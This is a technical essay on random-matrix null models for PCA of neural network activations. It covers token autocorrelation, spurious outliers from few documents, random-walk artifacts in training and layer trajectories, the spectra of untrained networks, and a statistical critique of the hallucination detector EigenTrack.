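The Marchenko–Pastur law and its small-sample corrections assume that the rows of the activation matrix are independent. This is rarely true in practice, because researchers usually run a model on a few long texts and keep the activation at every token, which is much easier than finding thousands of separate texts. Tokens from one text share a subject and a style, and a transformer computes neighbouring activations from almost the same preceding words. The sample therefore contains less information than the same number of independent tokens would, and its spectrum is wider than the law predicts even when the activations have no structure across coordinates.

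### Adding correlation between positions

The simplest null model with correlated tokens is

$$X = R^{1/2} Z\, \Sigma^{1/2},$$

where Z is an n by d matrix of independent entries with variance one, Σ is the population covariance of the coordinates, and R is an n by n matrix of correlations between token positions. Statisticians call this the separable model, because the covariance between coordinate i at token s and coordinate j at token t is the product $R_{st}\Sigma_{ij}$. Within one text, suppose that $R_{st}$ depends only on the distance k between the two tokens, which rules out activations that wander ever further from where they started. We can then write it as $\rho_k$, the autocorrelation at lag k.

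To see the effect on the participation ratio, let Σ be the identity, so that there is no structure to find. The participation ratio depends on the average squared eigenvalue, which we can write in terms of dot products between activation vectors:

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \lambda_j^2 = \frac{1}{d\,n^2}\sum_{s,t}\left(x_s^\top x_t\right)^2.$$

For Gaussian entries, the dot product of two tokens at lag k has mean $d\rho_k$ and variance $d(1+\rho_k^2)$, so its square averages $d^2\rho_k^2 + d(1+\rho_k^2)$. Over all n² pairs, the plain d terms contribute 1 to the result. The $d^2\rho_k^2$ terms contribute d/n for each lag, weighted by $\rho_k^2$, because almost every token has one partner at each lag in each direction. The remaining terms are negligible in a long sample, which leaves

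$$1+\gamma\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_k^2.$$

With independent tokens, only the lag k = 0 contributes, and the formula gives the familiar 1 + γ.

Suppose the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\rho_k = 0.9^{|k|}$. The sum of the squared autocorrelations over all lags is then (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5. For 16,384 tokens in a layer of width 4,096, this correlation raises the average squared eigenvalue from 1.25 to 3.38. The participation ratio of structureless data falls from about 3,277 to about 1,211, although its true value is still 4,096.

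Hisakado and Kaneko derive the same second moment in *Deformation of Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the correlated time series* (2024) and compare it with financial data. They cut a long series of price changes into columns, with three samples per dimension, so independent data should give a second moment of 1.333. Soybean price changes, with a lag-one correlation of −0.03, gave 1.333. Changes in the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars, with a lag-one correlation of −0.35, gave 1.419, and the formula predicts 1.415 from that lag alone. The formula squares the correlation, so its sign makes no difference.

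The same argument works when the population eigenvalues are unequal. The reciprocal of the naive participation ratio is then approximately equal to the reciprocal of the true value plus $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\rho_k^2$. This is the formula for independent samples with $n$ replaced by $n/\sum_k\rho_k^2$, where $\rho_k$ are the autocorrelations.

### The full spectrum

Yao (2011), in *A note on a Marčenko-Pastur type theorem for time series*, gives the whole limiting distribution when the coordinates are independent copies of one time series. Each value in the series must be a weighted sum of present and past random shocks. The shocks need a finite fourth moment, and the absolute weights must have a finite sum. For a series with variance one, the Stieltjes transform m of the sample spectrum satisfies

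$$z = -\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\frac{d\nu}{\gamma m+1/h(\nu)}, \qquad h(\nu)=\sum_k \rho_k\cos(k\nu).$$

The function h is the power spectrum of the series, which records how much of its variance comes from slow and fast fluctuations along the text. For independent tokens, h is 1 everywhere and the equation reduces to the earlier quadratic. For exponential decay with lag-one correlation r, the integral has a closed form:

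$$z = -\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{\left((1-r^2)\gamma m+1+r^2\right)^2-4r^2}}.$$

Solving this for r = 0.9 and γ = 0.25 gives a noise band from about 0.04 to 8.15, instead of 0.25 to 2.25. Nearly 600 of the 4,096 noise eigenvalues lie above 2.25, and a researcher who used the ordinary bulk edge would count them all as signal. Weaker correlation does less damage. In one of Yao's examples, with a correlation of 0.4 and five samples per dimension, the edge moves from 2.09 to 2.42. (Yao lists 2.88, because the series in that example has variance 1.19.)

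The separable model gives every direction the same memory, which is unlikely for a language model, since a direction that encodes the topic should change more slowly than one that encodes the current word. Liu and colleagues prove a more general law in which, after a suitable rotation, each coordinate j has its own power spectrum $h_j$. For the sample covariance, it becomes

$$m(z)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j\frac{1}{A_j-z},\qquad A_j=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\frac{h_j(\nu)}{1+\gamma K(\nu)}\,d\nu,\qquad K(\nu)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_j\frac{h_j(\nu)}{A_j-z}.$$

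The separable model is the special case in which the $h_j$ all have the same shape and differ only in scale. The proof requires short memory, meaning that the influence of past shocks dies away quickly. The formula for the participation ratio requires weaker assumptions. For Gaussian data whose coordinates are independent and have equal variance but different memories, it still holds with $\rho_k$ replaced by its average over the coordinates.

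### Effective sample size depends on the statistic

It is tempting to summarise all this by saying that 16,384 correlated tokens are worth some smaller number of independent ones. But that number depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. For the average of a coordinate, the usual correction divides n by the sum of the autocorrelations themselves, which is (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 in the example. The participation ratio needs the sum of their squares. For the bulk edge, we can ask how many independent tokens would put the edge at 8.15:

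| Quantity | Divide n by | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a coordinate | 19 | 862 |
| Bulk edge | 13.8 | 1,190 |
| Participation ratio | 9.5 | 1,720 |
| Rank of the activation matrix | 1 | 16,384 |

Using the factor of 19 in the participation ratio formula would give 712 for structureless data instead of 1,211, so a measured ratio of 900 would appear to be above the noise value when it is well below it. With negative correlations, the corrections for the average and the spectrum can even go in opposite directions. For example, a lag-one correlation of −0.35 makes an average more precise than it would be with independent samples, but still widens the spectrum.

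Costa, Hoshisashi and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental limits of stability inference in high-dimensional complex systems*, apply the squared version to each direction of a system that relaxes towards equilibrium, such as an ecosystem. They then treat the data as a smaller independent sample and conclude that the sample covariance stops being invertible once the effective sample size falls below the dimension. This doesn't follow, because Yao's theorem gives a block of zero eigenvalues only when the actual number of samples is below the dimension. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.04 even though the effective sample size of 1,720 is far below the dimension of 4,096.

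### Correlations that hardly decay

Exponential decay is a mild case, because tokens 50 positions apart are almost uncorrelated. Hisakado and Kaneko also consider power-law decay, in which $\rho_k = (k+1)^{-a}$. The sum of squares converges if $a$ is greater than 1/2. Otherwise it diverges, and the second moment grows without limit as the series gets longer. The growth is slow when $a$ is exactly 1/2, where the sum is about 12 for separate texts of 1,024 tokens and about 18 for texts of 16,384 tokens.

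The largest eigenvalue can grow without bound even when the second moment stays finite, contrary to their argument, because a few eigenvalues among thousands can grow without much effect on the average square. The slowest fluctuations along the text determine the largest eigenvalues, and the variance of those fluctuations depends on the sum of the autocorrelations, which diverges when the autocorrelations decay with an exponent of 1 or less. So for exponents between 1/2 and 1, the participation ratio has a stable noise baseline but the bulk edge does not.

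Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how activations correlate across tokens in Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B, Pythia-160M and two sizes of Gemma 2, using Wikipedia articles and The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They centred the activations, scaled them to an average squared length of one, and computed the autocorrelation at each distance as the average dot product between tokens that far apart. In all five models, the sum of these autocorrelations grew roughly steadily with depth. At long distances the autocorrelation levelled off above zero, at a higher level in deeper layers.

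This plateau comes from the average activation of each text. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens within each text, the decaying part of the autocorrelation disappeared and the plateau remained. When they instead subtracted each text's average, the plateau disappeared, and the summed autocorrelation roughly levelled off in the second half of the network rather than growing all the way through, as it had before.

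A plateau is an extreme case of slow decay, with an exponent of zero. In texts of L tokens with a plateau of height c, the squared autocorrelations add up to at least about $Lc^2$. A plateau of 0.2 in texts of 1,024 tokens contributes about 41, over four times the whole sum in the exponential example. Together with the measurements, this implies that a fixed set of tokens has a smaller effective sample size in deeper layers, so the participation ratio of structureless data would fall with depth. Part of any observed decline in dimension towards the output could therefore be a sampling effect. Neither paper tests this inference, and the size of the effect can't be calculated from Cagnetta and Acevedo's totals because they sum the autocorrelations rather than their squares.

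The size of the data set still matters. Wang and colleagues' attention study used 10 million tokens. Even if correlation reduced the effective sample size a hundredfold, the study would still have the equivalent of 100,000 independent vectors, or 24 per dimension. The same reduction would leave a study of 20,000 tokens with the equivalent of 200 independent vectors.

An untrained network isn't necessarily the right baseline either. In a small transformer that Cagnetta and Acevedo trained on synthetic sequences, the autocorrelation before training was the same at every distance because attention was spread almost evenly over the context. Training removed this uniform correlation and built up correlations at particular distances. Comparing trained and untrained activations on the same tokens can therefore mix a difference in structure with a difference in effective sample size.

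### Outliers made by a handful of documents

The plateau also produces outliers. If we replace each activation with its document's average, M documents give only M distinct vectors. After centring, these vectors span at most M − 1 dimensions, however many tokens each document contains. Variation between documents therefore has low rank when there are few documents.

Suppose that 16 documents supply 1,024 tokens each, in a layer of width 4,096. Each document has its own average activation, drawn at random with variance 0.2 in every direction, and each token adds independent noise of variance 0.8. The population covariance is the identity, so no direction is special. But the sample spectrum has 15 outliers between about 46 and 59, far above a noise band that ends near 1.8, and together they hold about 19% of the variance. Dividing the same number of tokens among more documents changes the outliers:

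| Documents | Tokens per document | Outliers | Approximate position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 15 | 46–59 |
| 32 | 512 | 31 | 22–31 |
| 64 | 256 | 63 | 11–17 |

These outliers are accidents of sampling, because 16 other documents would give 15 unrelated directions. But a persistent direction can be real. Cagnetta and Acevedo studied features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions that are easier to interpret. They removed one persistent feature at a time from runs of tokens in which it was active, and the autocorrelation within those runs fell by 3% to 13%. Removing a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist lowered the autocorrelation by less than 1%. So at least some of the correlation between tokens comes from content that the model represents, such as the topic of a passage.

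Whether a topic direction counts as structure depends on the population the claim covers. If a corpus regularly contains both recipes and legal contracts, the direction that separates them is part of the population covariance and should reappear in new recipes and contracts. The direction that separates one recipe from 15 other texts probably won't reappear. As the researcher adds documents, the eigenvalues of accidental outliers fall back into the bulk, while the eigenvalue of a real direction levels off near its population variance. For a claim about only these 16 texts, all 15 directions are real, but such a claim supports few conclusions about the model in general.

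The number of documents also limits which real directions PCA can detect. In the example, the document averages have a background variance of 0.2, so PCA on these averages finds a topic direction only if its extra variance between documents exceeds $0.2\sqrt{d/M}$. This threshold is 3.2 with 16 documents and 0.4 with 1,024. Taking more tokens from the same 16 documents barely lowers it.

### EigenTrack's short windows

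*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Marchenko–Pastur baseline on consecutive tokens to detect hallucinations while a model is still generating text. At each step, it stacks the activations of the most recent tokens into a small matrix, with several layers side by side. It then computes 22 statistics of the matrix's spectrum, including the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, and passes them to a small recurrent network that classifies the text. Windows of 25 to 50 tokens gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

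Ettori and colleagues justify the baseline by arguing that layer normalisation centres and scales each token's activations, and that nearly orthogonal weight matrices spread them evenly over all directions. This argument considers each token separately, but the law also requires tokens to be independent of one another, and consecutive tokens are strongly correlated.

In a window this short, correlation between tokens concentrates the noise in far fewer directions. For 30 independent noise vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the first direction holds about 4% of the total variance and the participation ratio is about 30. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring vectors and decays exponentially with distance, the first direction holds about 45% and the participation ratio is about 3.7, even though the coordinates are still independent. A large leading eigenvalue in a window may therefore mean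 only that the activations changed slowly.

The classifier may still work, because it is trained on labelled examples and only requires statistics that differ between the classes. Distance from a baseline can differ between them even if the baseline is unsuitable. For hallucinations, the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated example above a random factual one, was between 0.82 and 0.94 across seven models. On LLaMa-7B it was 0.89, against 0.87 for the best other method compared.

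Independent noise is an unsuitable baseline, and using it does undermine Ettori and colleagues' explanation of their results. They describe hallucinated sequences as closer to noise, with higher entropy, but elsewhere attribute their results to hallucinations pulling eigenvalues out of the noise band and lowering the entropy. With this baseline, neither account separates a change in the structure of the activations from a change in how quickly they vary. The two classes also differ in their text, because the hallucinated examples come from pairing a passage with a random question. Noise with the same autocorrelation as the activations would be a better reference for each window.

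### Ways to handle correlated tokens

The cleanest remedy is to take one token per document, at a random or fixed position, as Chun and colleagues did when they used the last token of each sentence. If the documents are independent, so are the samples, and all the earlier formulas apply. However, 16,384 samples then require 16,384 documents. Taking every fiftieth token from a few long documents requires far fewer documents and removes short-range correlation, but it doesn't remove the plateau.

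For the participation ratio, the researcher can keep all the tokens and change the estimator. Chun and colleagues' correction leaves out comparisons of a vector with itself. When tokens are correlated, the natural extension is to leave out every comparison between tokens of the same document, including in the terms that correct for the unknown mean. The remaining pairs are independent, so the autocorrelation no longer affects their squared dot products.

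Subtracting each document's average, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did, removes the plateau and would remove all 15 outliers in the example with 16 documents. But it also removes real differences between topics, so the result can only support claims about variation within documents. Short-range correlation remains, so the noise baseline still has to account for it.

In document-level resampling, the researcher draws whole documents with replacement, keeps all their tokens together, and repeats the analysis many times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty that comes from the particular texts used. Repeated documents add exact duplicates, which push the participation ratio down further, so the average of the results is not a null value.

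Split-half checks should also divide the data by document. Randomly splitting the tokens of the 16 documents would put part of every document in both halves. The 15 accidental directions from one half would then explain about 19% of the variance in the other and appear to replicate, but they would explain about 0.4% in new documents.

Parallel analysis can account for correlated tokens by using circular shifts instead of ordinary shuffling. Shuffling destroys the autocorrelation along with the relationships between coordinates, which makes the null spectrum too narrow. A circular shift moves each coordinate's sequence of values along the text by an independent random distance, wrapping values from the end back to the beginning. Each coordinate keeps its variance and almost all of its autocorrelation, but the coordinates no longer line up.

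Shifting within each document leaves the document's average unchanged, so the outliers caused by differences between documents remain in the surrogate data. This is useful when testing for structure beyond those differences. To break up the differences as well, the researcher can cut the documents to equal length and, separately for each coordinate, shuffle the blocks of values among documents. With only a few documents, few distinct shuffles are possible, and this still tests only whether the coordinates are independent.

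The researcher can also simulate noise with the measured autocorrelation and run it through the same analysis. Tolkowsky, Meidler and Zuk (2026), in *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion*, do something similar for covariances between earlier and later states of a simulated process. They derive an exact noise edge for independent pairs of states, but note that when time windows overlap, a cutoff based on the nominal number of pairs can be too low. For real generative models, they therefore set the cutoff by running simulated noise through the whole procedure. For activations, the simulation should also match the number and lengths of the documents, because a single long series with the same average autocorrelation would not reproduce the outliers that a few documents create.

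## Why does a random walk look low-dimensional?

The null models so far describe activations that vary around a fixed average. Some sequences wander instead, such as a network's parameters during training, or the residual stream as each layer adds its output. The simplest null model for these is a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) shows that even when the steps of a walk in 10,000 dimensions are equally likely to point in any direction, the first principal component holds about 61% of the walk's variance and the first two hold about 76%. More data won't correct this, because the variance of a walk grows with every step, and there is no population covariance for the sample covariance to converge to.

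### Where the cosines come from

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n positions of the walk, and let D be the matrix that subtracts each row from the next, so that the rows of DX are the steps. If each step has length 1 and there are far more dimensions than steps, independent steps are almost at right angles, so the matrix of their dot products is close to the identity. D discards only a constant vector added to every row, and centring X removes the same thing. We can therefore invert D on the centred positions, and their dot products form approximately the pseudoinverse of $D^\top D$.

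The matrix $D^\top D$ turns a sequence u into $2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1}$, with slightly different entries at the two ends. A cosine wave passes through this operation with its shape unchanged:

$$u_t = \cos\frac{\pi k(t-\tfrac12)}{n} \quad\text{is multiplied by}\quad 2-2\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}.$$

The ends also work, because the wave is symmetric about them. Inverting the multiplier gives the PCA eigenvalues, up to a common factor:

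$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2-2\cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

Since the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, component $k$ accounts for a fraction $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance. The participation ratio of this spectrum is exactly 2.5, however many dimensions the walk has. For 1,000 independent noise vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the participation ratio would be about 909.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the same shares differently, by approximating the matrices with ones whose rows wrap around. Their formula for a finite walk divides by the total variance before centring. That total is three times too large, so the formula would give the first component only 20% of the variance. Their final formula is still correct because they rescale the shares to add up to 1.

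The walk's projection onto component k is a cosine with k half-periods and an amplitude proportional to 1/k. The first projection therefore moves in one direction throughout the walk, while the second reverses halfway and returns to its starting value. Plotting two of these projections against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at different frequencies in two directions. The first two components give a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, and the first and third give an S-shaped cubic.

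The squared distance between two positions in the walk roughly equals the number of steps between them. Early positions are far from late ones, so the direction of greatest variance separates early from late.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The spectrum closely followed the formula, and the projections were almost indistinguishable from the predicted cosines. Steps whose variance differed between directions gave nearly the same spectrum. Momentum, which makes successive steps similar, changes the shares in a short walk but not in the limit of a long one.

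The derivation requires only that the steps be equally long and at right angles to each other, so it also applies to steps that aren't random. For example, 32 such steps give a first component with 61% of the variance even if a deterministic computation produced them.

### Training that resembles a walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with the parameters of two models during training. One was ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. They trained it for 150,000 steps and recorded its parameters at each of the first, middle and last 1,500 steps, then randomly projected them into 30,000 dimensions to make PCA feasible. The spectrum generally matched that of a random walk, except that the first component was larger, especially near the end of training. They interpret this as a random walk with drift, meaning a constant push in one direction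 added to the random steps.

The other model, a linear classifier of small images, at first followed a more directed path than a random walk. By the middle of training, the later part of its spectrum had flattened, which matches the prediction for a walk that a restoring force keeps near a minimum.

A smooth curve in the first two components is poor evidence of a simple, low-dimensional training path, since steps in thousands of unrelated directions produce the same curve. Training was not aimless, though, because ResNet-50-v2 reached 71% accuracy on validation images, which a random walk through its parameters would not.

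### Spurious factors in economics

Economists use PCA to look for a few common factors, such as the business cycle, behind hundreds of economic series. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) describes an early warning from Uhlig, who discussed a study of 245 quarterly series in 2009. He simulated independent series that were as persistent as the real ones. He at first suspected a coding error, because a few "factors" explained about as much of the simulated data as of the real data.

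Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, explain why series that behave like random walks look low-dimensional. A few components account for nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors count these components as factors. After they are removed, tests often reject the hypothesis that the remainder is still a random walk, which makes it look even more as if the factors had caused most of the random-walk behavior.

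Their later paper extends the result to series that slowly drift back towards an average. In one example, each series has a memory lasting at least a tenth of the sample, and the first spurious factor still explains 38% of the variation. The theorem holds whether there are more series or more time points, so the walk doesn't need far more dimensions than steps. Its steps do have to be spread over many directions, with no single direction dominating their total variance.

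In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) show that the effect persists when only some of the variables are random walks. They simulated 50 independent random walks and 50 series of independent noise over 100 time points, and standardised every series. The first three components explained 22.6%, 9.9% and 5.6% of the variance, 38% in total, even though no two series were related. With 1,000 time points, the first component still explained 22.6%.

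The first component's share is below 61% mainly because half of the variance comes from the noise series. Standardising also lowers it by shrinking the walks that wandered furthest. A common criterion for counting factors always gave at least two in the samples with 100 time points, and almost always three or more in those with 1,000.

Hamilton and colleagues remove the false factors by predicting each series from its own past and running PCA on the prediction errors. With one-step predictions, the first component explained 4.1% of the variance at 100 time points, and the criterion found no factors in any sample. The 4.1% is close to the Marchenko–Pastur value of 4%, since a square matrix of noise has a bulk edge of 4 and the 100 standardised series have a total variance of 100.

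### Oscillations in smooth data

PCA can produce the same waves from smooth data that don't follow a random walk. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, discussed by Dyer and Kording (2023) in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, demonstrates this for signals common in neuroscience. If the similarity between the data at two moments depends only on the time between them, the components are approximately sine and cosine waves, and the slowest waves explain the most variance.

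Brief signals that arrive at different times have a similar effect. If many neurons each respond with a single smooth bump, some earlier and some later, the components oscillate even though no neuron does. This happens because a few slow waves can be combined to approximate a bump at any time. Dyer and Kording add that more specialised methods have the same weakness. For example, jPCA is designed to detect rotations in neural activity and can find them where none exist.

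They conclude that any result of dimensionality reduction is compatible with many explanations. For smooth data, these include almost every process that changes slowly, so we can't tell from the wave shape which one produced the data.

### Paths through layers, tokens and reasoning steps

Vaintrob's blog post *The purposeful drunkard* brings the problem to interpretability. It plots the first two principal components of random walks in more and more dimensions. In 5 dimensions the path looks random, but in 500 it seems to move purposefully from left to right.

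Vaintrob had made this mistake in his own work. He and Nina Panickssery were sampling a network's parameters with a random procedure, and all their large-scale measurements showed that it was unbiased. But the first two components formed smooth curves, so they concluded that the procedure must be drifting in some hidden direction. He tried the same plot on a random walk only later.

Vaintrob also describes plots of activations from layer to layer, which other researchers read as showing two behaviours. One develops steadily with depth, and the other peaks in the middle layers and then returns to its starting level. These are the first two cosines of a random walk. If the layers' updates to the residual stream are nearly at right angles and similar in length, the two behaviours will appear whatever the layers compute. But Vaintrob overstates this when he writes that random-walk behaviour across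 layers means there is no pattern in the processing, because the plot would look the same even if each update did something specific and useful.

Activations along tokens are less like a walk, since they don't accumulate from one token to the next in the same way. But slowly decaying correlation can make them resemble one over a limited stretch of text. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein calculate that a sequence with lag-one correlation 0.999 behaves like a free random walk for about the first 500 steps from its centre. Researchers who plot reasoning steps may add smoothness by averaging activations over long or overlapping windows. A smooth arc from question to answer could then come from the averaging and the shared context rather than from the progress of the reasoning.

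One commenter on the post warns against dismissing every turning point in training checkpoints. The commenter suggests that if a network develops in stages, the first component tends to track how far development has progressed, and the turning point of the second tends to mark the middle of development, which may differ from the halfway point in time. The commenter had only partly proved this. Changes in step size can also move the turning point, so its position needs to be compared with simulated walks whose steps shrink or grow in the same way.

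### Separating a driven path from a walk

A permutation test like parallel analysis, another possible reply, is unsuitable here because shuffling each coordinate over time also destroys the walk. With 1,000 positions in 10,000 dimensions, the first component of the shuffled data would hold about 0.2% of the variance, so a pure random walk whose first component holds 61% would appear to have very strong structure. The circular shifts that suit stationary tokens also fail. They turn the slowest variation of a walk into two components with about 30% of the variance each, so the walk's 61% would again look significant.

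To build a suitable surrogate path, the researcher takes the difference between each pair of successive positions, flips the sign of each whole difference vector at random, and adds the differences up again. This preserves each step's length and the line along which it points, but removes any consistent direction of travel. Repeating the procedure gives a null distribution for the first principal component's share of the variance, or for the distance between the start and end of the path.

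The distance is often more sensitive. For a walk in many dimensions, the squared distance from start to end is close to the sum of the squared step lengths. The table shows what a small, constant drift does to 1,000 steps in 4,096 dimensions, when the random part of each step has length 1:

| Drift per step | 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in first component | 61% | 73% | 93% |
| Squared distance ÷ sum of squared steps | 1.0 | 1.9 | 10.9 |

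Without drift, the ratio in the last row has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so even the smaller drift is easy to detect. But momentum also raises the ratio, because similar successive steps carry the path further. If successive steps are correlated, the researcher should flip them in blocks longer than the correlation lasts.

Shuffling the order of the steps preserves their sum, so every surrogate path has the same start and end as the original. Comparing the original path with these surrogates therefore controls for net displacement and tests whether the order of the steps matters, for instance because the path changes direction halfway through.

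Onatski and Wang advise always comparing PCA on the original series with PCA on its differences. A walk with independent steps loses its dominant components after differencing, while steps that repeatedly use the same few directions produce outliers in both analyses. A constant drift, though, doesn't appear in the PCA on differences, because centring subtracts it. The blog post *Beware of Spurious Factors* describes a less formal check from the same work, in which the researcher plots the estimated factors next to purely spurious ones to see whether they look alike.

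Repeated runs provide stronger evidence, but only if the researcher compares directions instead of shapes. Two independent walks both produce a parabola, so seeing the same curve for a second prompt is not a replication. Averaging many runs doesn't remove the curve, because the average of independent walks is another random walk, with 61% of its variance in the first component. However, the average of 100 independent walks has only about 1% of the variance of a single walk, while the average of runs that share a path retains much more.

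The researcher can also centre each run separately and then stack the runs in one matrix. With 100 independent walks in 4,096 dimensions, the first component then explains less than 1% of the variance, whereas a shared direction of travel still stands out.

The most direct test is to fit the components on one run and project another run onto them. For independent walks in 4,096 dimensions, the first two components explain about 76% of the variance in the run used to fit them and about 0.05% in the other. Splitting one run into odd and even positions would not work, because neighbouring positions are almost identical, so components fitted on one half would also explain about 76% of the variance in the other half. Training runs that start from different random parameters are also hard to compare this way, because equivalent units can end up in a different order, which can make the same solution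 lie in different directions.

If a direction carries over between prompts, the paths share something, but it may be only their position in the text or the format of the answer. To support a claim about reasoning, the researcher would need to show that the direction accounts for much less variance in texts of similar length and format that involve no reasoning.

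## Do the activations of real networks have a noise bulk?

In an electrocardiogram, the bulk contains measurement error. A network with fixed weights has almost no measurement error, because it computes the same activations whenever it receives the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. The only random step in collecting an activation matrix is the choice of texts. Any bulk in the spectrum must therefore come from real variation between inputs, spread over many directions that are each too weak to stand out, and distorted by sampling error.

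Taking more samples removes the distortion. For a layer of width 4,096 with a flat population spectrum, 10 million independent vectors would shrink the band to between 0.96 and 1.04 times the average variance. If the directions have different variances, the band narrows only until it matches the population spectrum. In both cases, sampling error affects only the spread of the eigenvalues. Their average is the real variance of the activations, all of which depends on the input.

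### Features that produce a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum

Some compression work treats the bulk as noise in a stronger sense. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), the full thesis behind RMT-KD, describes outlier eigenvalues as "carriers of causal information" and contrasts them with noise-like variability. If this is right, a spectrum that fits the Marchenko–Pastur law should contain little that matters to the network.

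But activations made entirely of features can fit the law perfectly. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Wang and colleagues give as the motivation for sparse autoencoders, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not at right angles to one another. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 represents 40,960 features in random directions, and the features vary independently with equal strength. If $g_k$ is a Gaussian vector pointing along feature k, the population covariance is approximately

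$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{40{,}960}\sum_{k=1}^{40{,}960} g_k g_k^\top.$$

The sample covariance of 40,960 noise vectors has the same formula. The population eigenvalues therefore follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with an aspect ratio of 0.1 and run from 0.47 to 1.73, even though the data contain no noise and the number of samples is unlimited. With 16,384 samples, the variance of the eigenvalues would be about 0.35, of which 0.25 comes from sampling and 0.1 from the features. A researcher who compared the spectrum with the law for 16,384 samples would find the band too wide, but one who fitted the aspect ratio as well as σ² might not notice the excess width.

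Removing low-variance directions tests Ettori's reading more directly. In the projection experiment by Wang and colleagues, recovering nearly all of the language modelling loss took almost every dimension of the residual stream and 95.3% of the dimensions of the MLP outputs. Most low-variance directions at these two sites therefore cannot be removed without raising the loss. Attention outputs needed far fewer dimensions, which fits Ettori's reading better, but their weakest directions have low variance mainly because the output projection shrinks them, not because they are noise.

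### Untrained networks

An untrained network provides a different null model, in which the architecture and inputs are real but the weights are random. Pennington and Worah derived the spectrum for one layer with Gaussian weights and inputs, and Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, extended the result to other distributions with light tails. With one row per input, the activation matrix is

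$$Y = f\!\left(\frac{XW}{\sqrt{d_0}}\right),$$

where X holds n inputs with $d_0$ coordinates each, W holds the weights, and the activation function f acts on each entry separately. All entries of X and W are independent, with mean zero and variance one. If f has mean zero for a standard Gaussian input z, the limiting spectrum depends on f only through two numbers:

$$\theta_1 = \mathbb{E}[f(z)^2], \qquad \theta_2 = \big(\mathbb{E}[f'(z)]\big)^2.$$

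To see why, split f(z) into a multiple of z and a remainder that is uncorrelated with z. The linear part has variance $\theta_2$ and the remainder has variance $\theta_1-\theta_2$. With 4,096 inputs, two neurons with random weights have a chance correlation of about 1/64 before the activation function. Their linear parts keep this correlation, but the correlation between their remainders is at most about its square, 1/4,096. Each row of the covariance has 4,095 such entries, whose squares add up to about 1 for the linear parts and about 0.0002 for the remainders. The remainders therefore affect the bulk as independent noise would. *A traffic approach for profiled Pennington-Worah matrices* (2024) proves that the matrix has the same limiting spectrum as a linear layer plus an independent noise matrix, with an explicit rank-two correction.

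This "noise" is an exact function of the input. In the extreme case, $\theta_2 = 0$, which holds for a cosine with its average subtracted, the spectrum is exactly Marchenko–Pastur. Benigni and Péché prove that for bounded activation functions with $\theta_2 = 0$, the spectrum stays Marchenko–Pastur through any fixed number of layers. Every layer of a deep network can therefore have the spectrum of pure noise even though the input determines every activation.

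For most activation functions, the linear part is larger. Write β for the linear share, $\theta_2/\theta_1$. For a centred ReLU it is about 0.73. (A ReLU has a corner, which the theorem doesn't allow, but it does cover a smoothed version called softplus.) With unlimited inputs and an average variance of 1, the population covariance of the layer is approximately

$$\Sigma = (1-\beta)\,I + \beta\,\frac{W^\top W}{d_0}.$$

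If the layer has 4,096 input dimensions and 4,096 neurons, the eigenvalues of this matrix run from 0.27 to 3.20. With 16,384 samples, the sample bulk ends near 4.0, while the edge for independent entries is 2.25. A researcher who used 2.25 as the cutoff would find many "outliers" in an untrained layer.

Real inputs don't have independent coordinates. *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks* (2017) treats the data as fixed and only the weights as random, and shows that the activations' Gram matrix still behaves like a sample covariance matrix. Benigni and Péché point out that in this setting the spectrum can depend on more than the mean and variance of the weights, so universality fails.

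Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, follow the spectrum through several layers. They assume nearly orthogonal inputs, Gaussian weights, and a smooth activation function scaled to mean zero and variance one. To predict each layer's spectrum, they multiply the previous layer's eigenvalues by β, add 1 − β, and apply the Marchenko–Pastur equation. The equation applies because a finite number of random neurons has the same effect as a finite number of samples. Their predictions agreed with the spectra of random networks applied to CIFAR-10 images.

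Their result gives a simple rule for the participation ratio with unlimited inputs:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{out}}} = \frac{1}{d} + \frac{\beta^2}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{in}}}.$$

For inputs with 4,096 independent coordinates and layers of width 4,096, the null values are:

| Null model | PR, unlimited inputs | PR, 16,384 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent entries | 4,096 | 3,277 |
| One random ReLU layer | 2,663 | 2,291 |
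| Many random ReLU layers | 1,892 | 1,696 |

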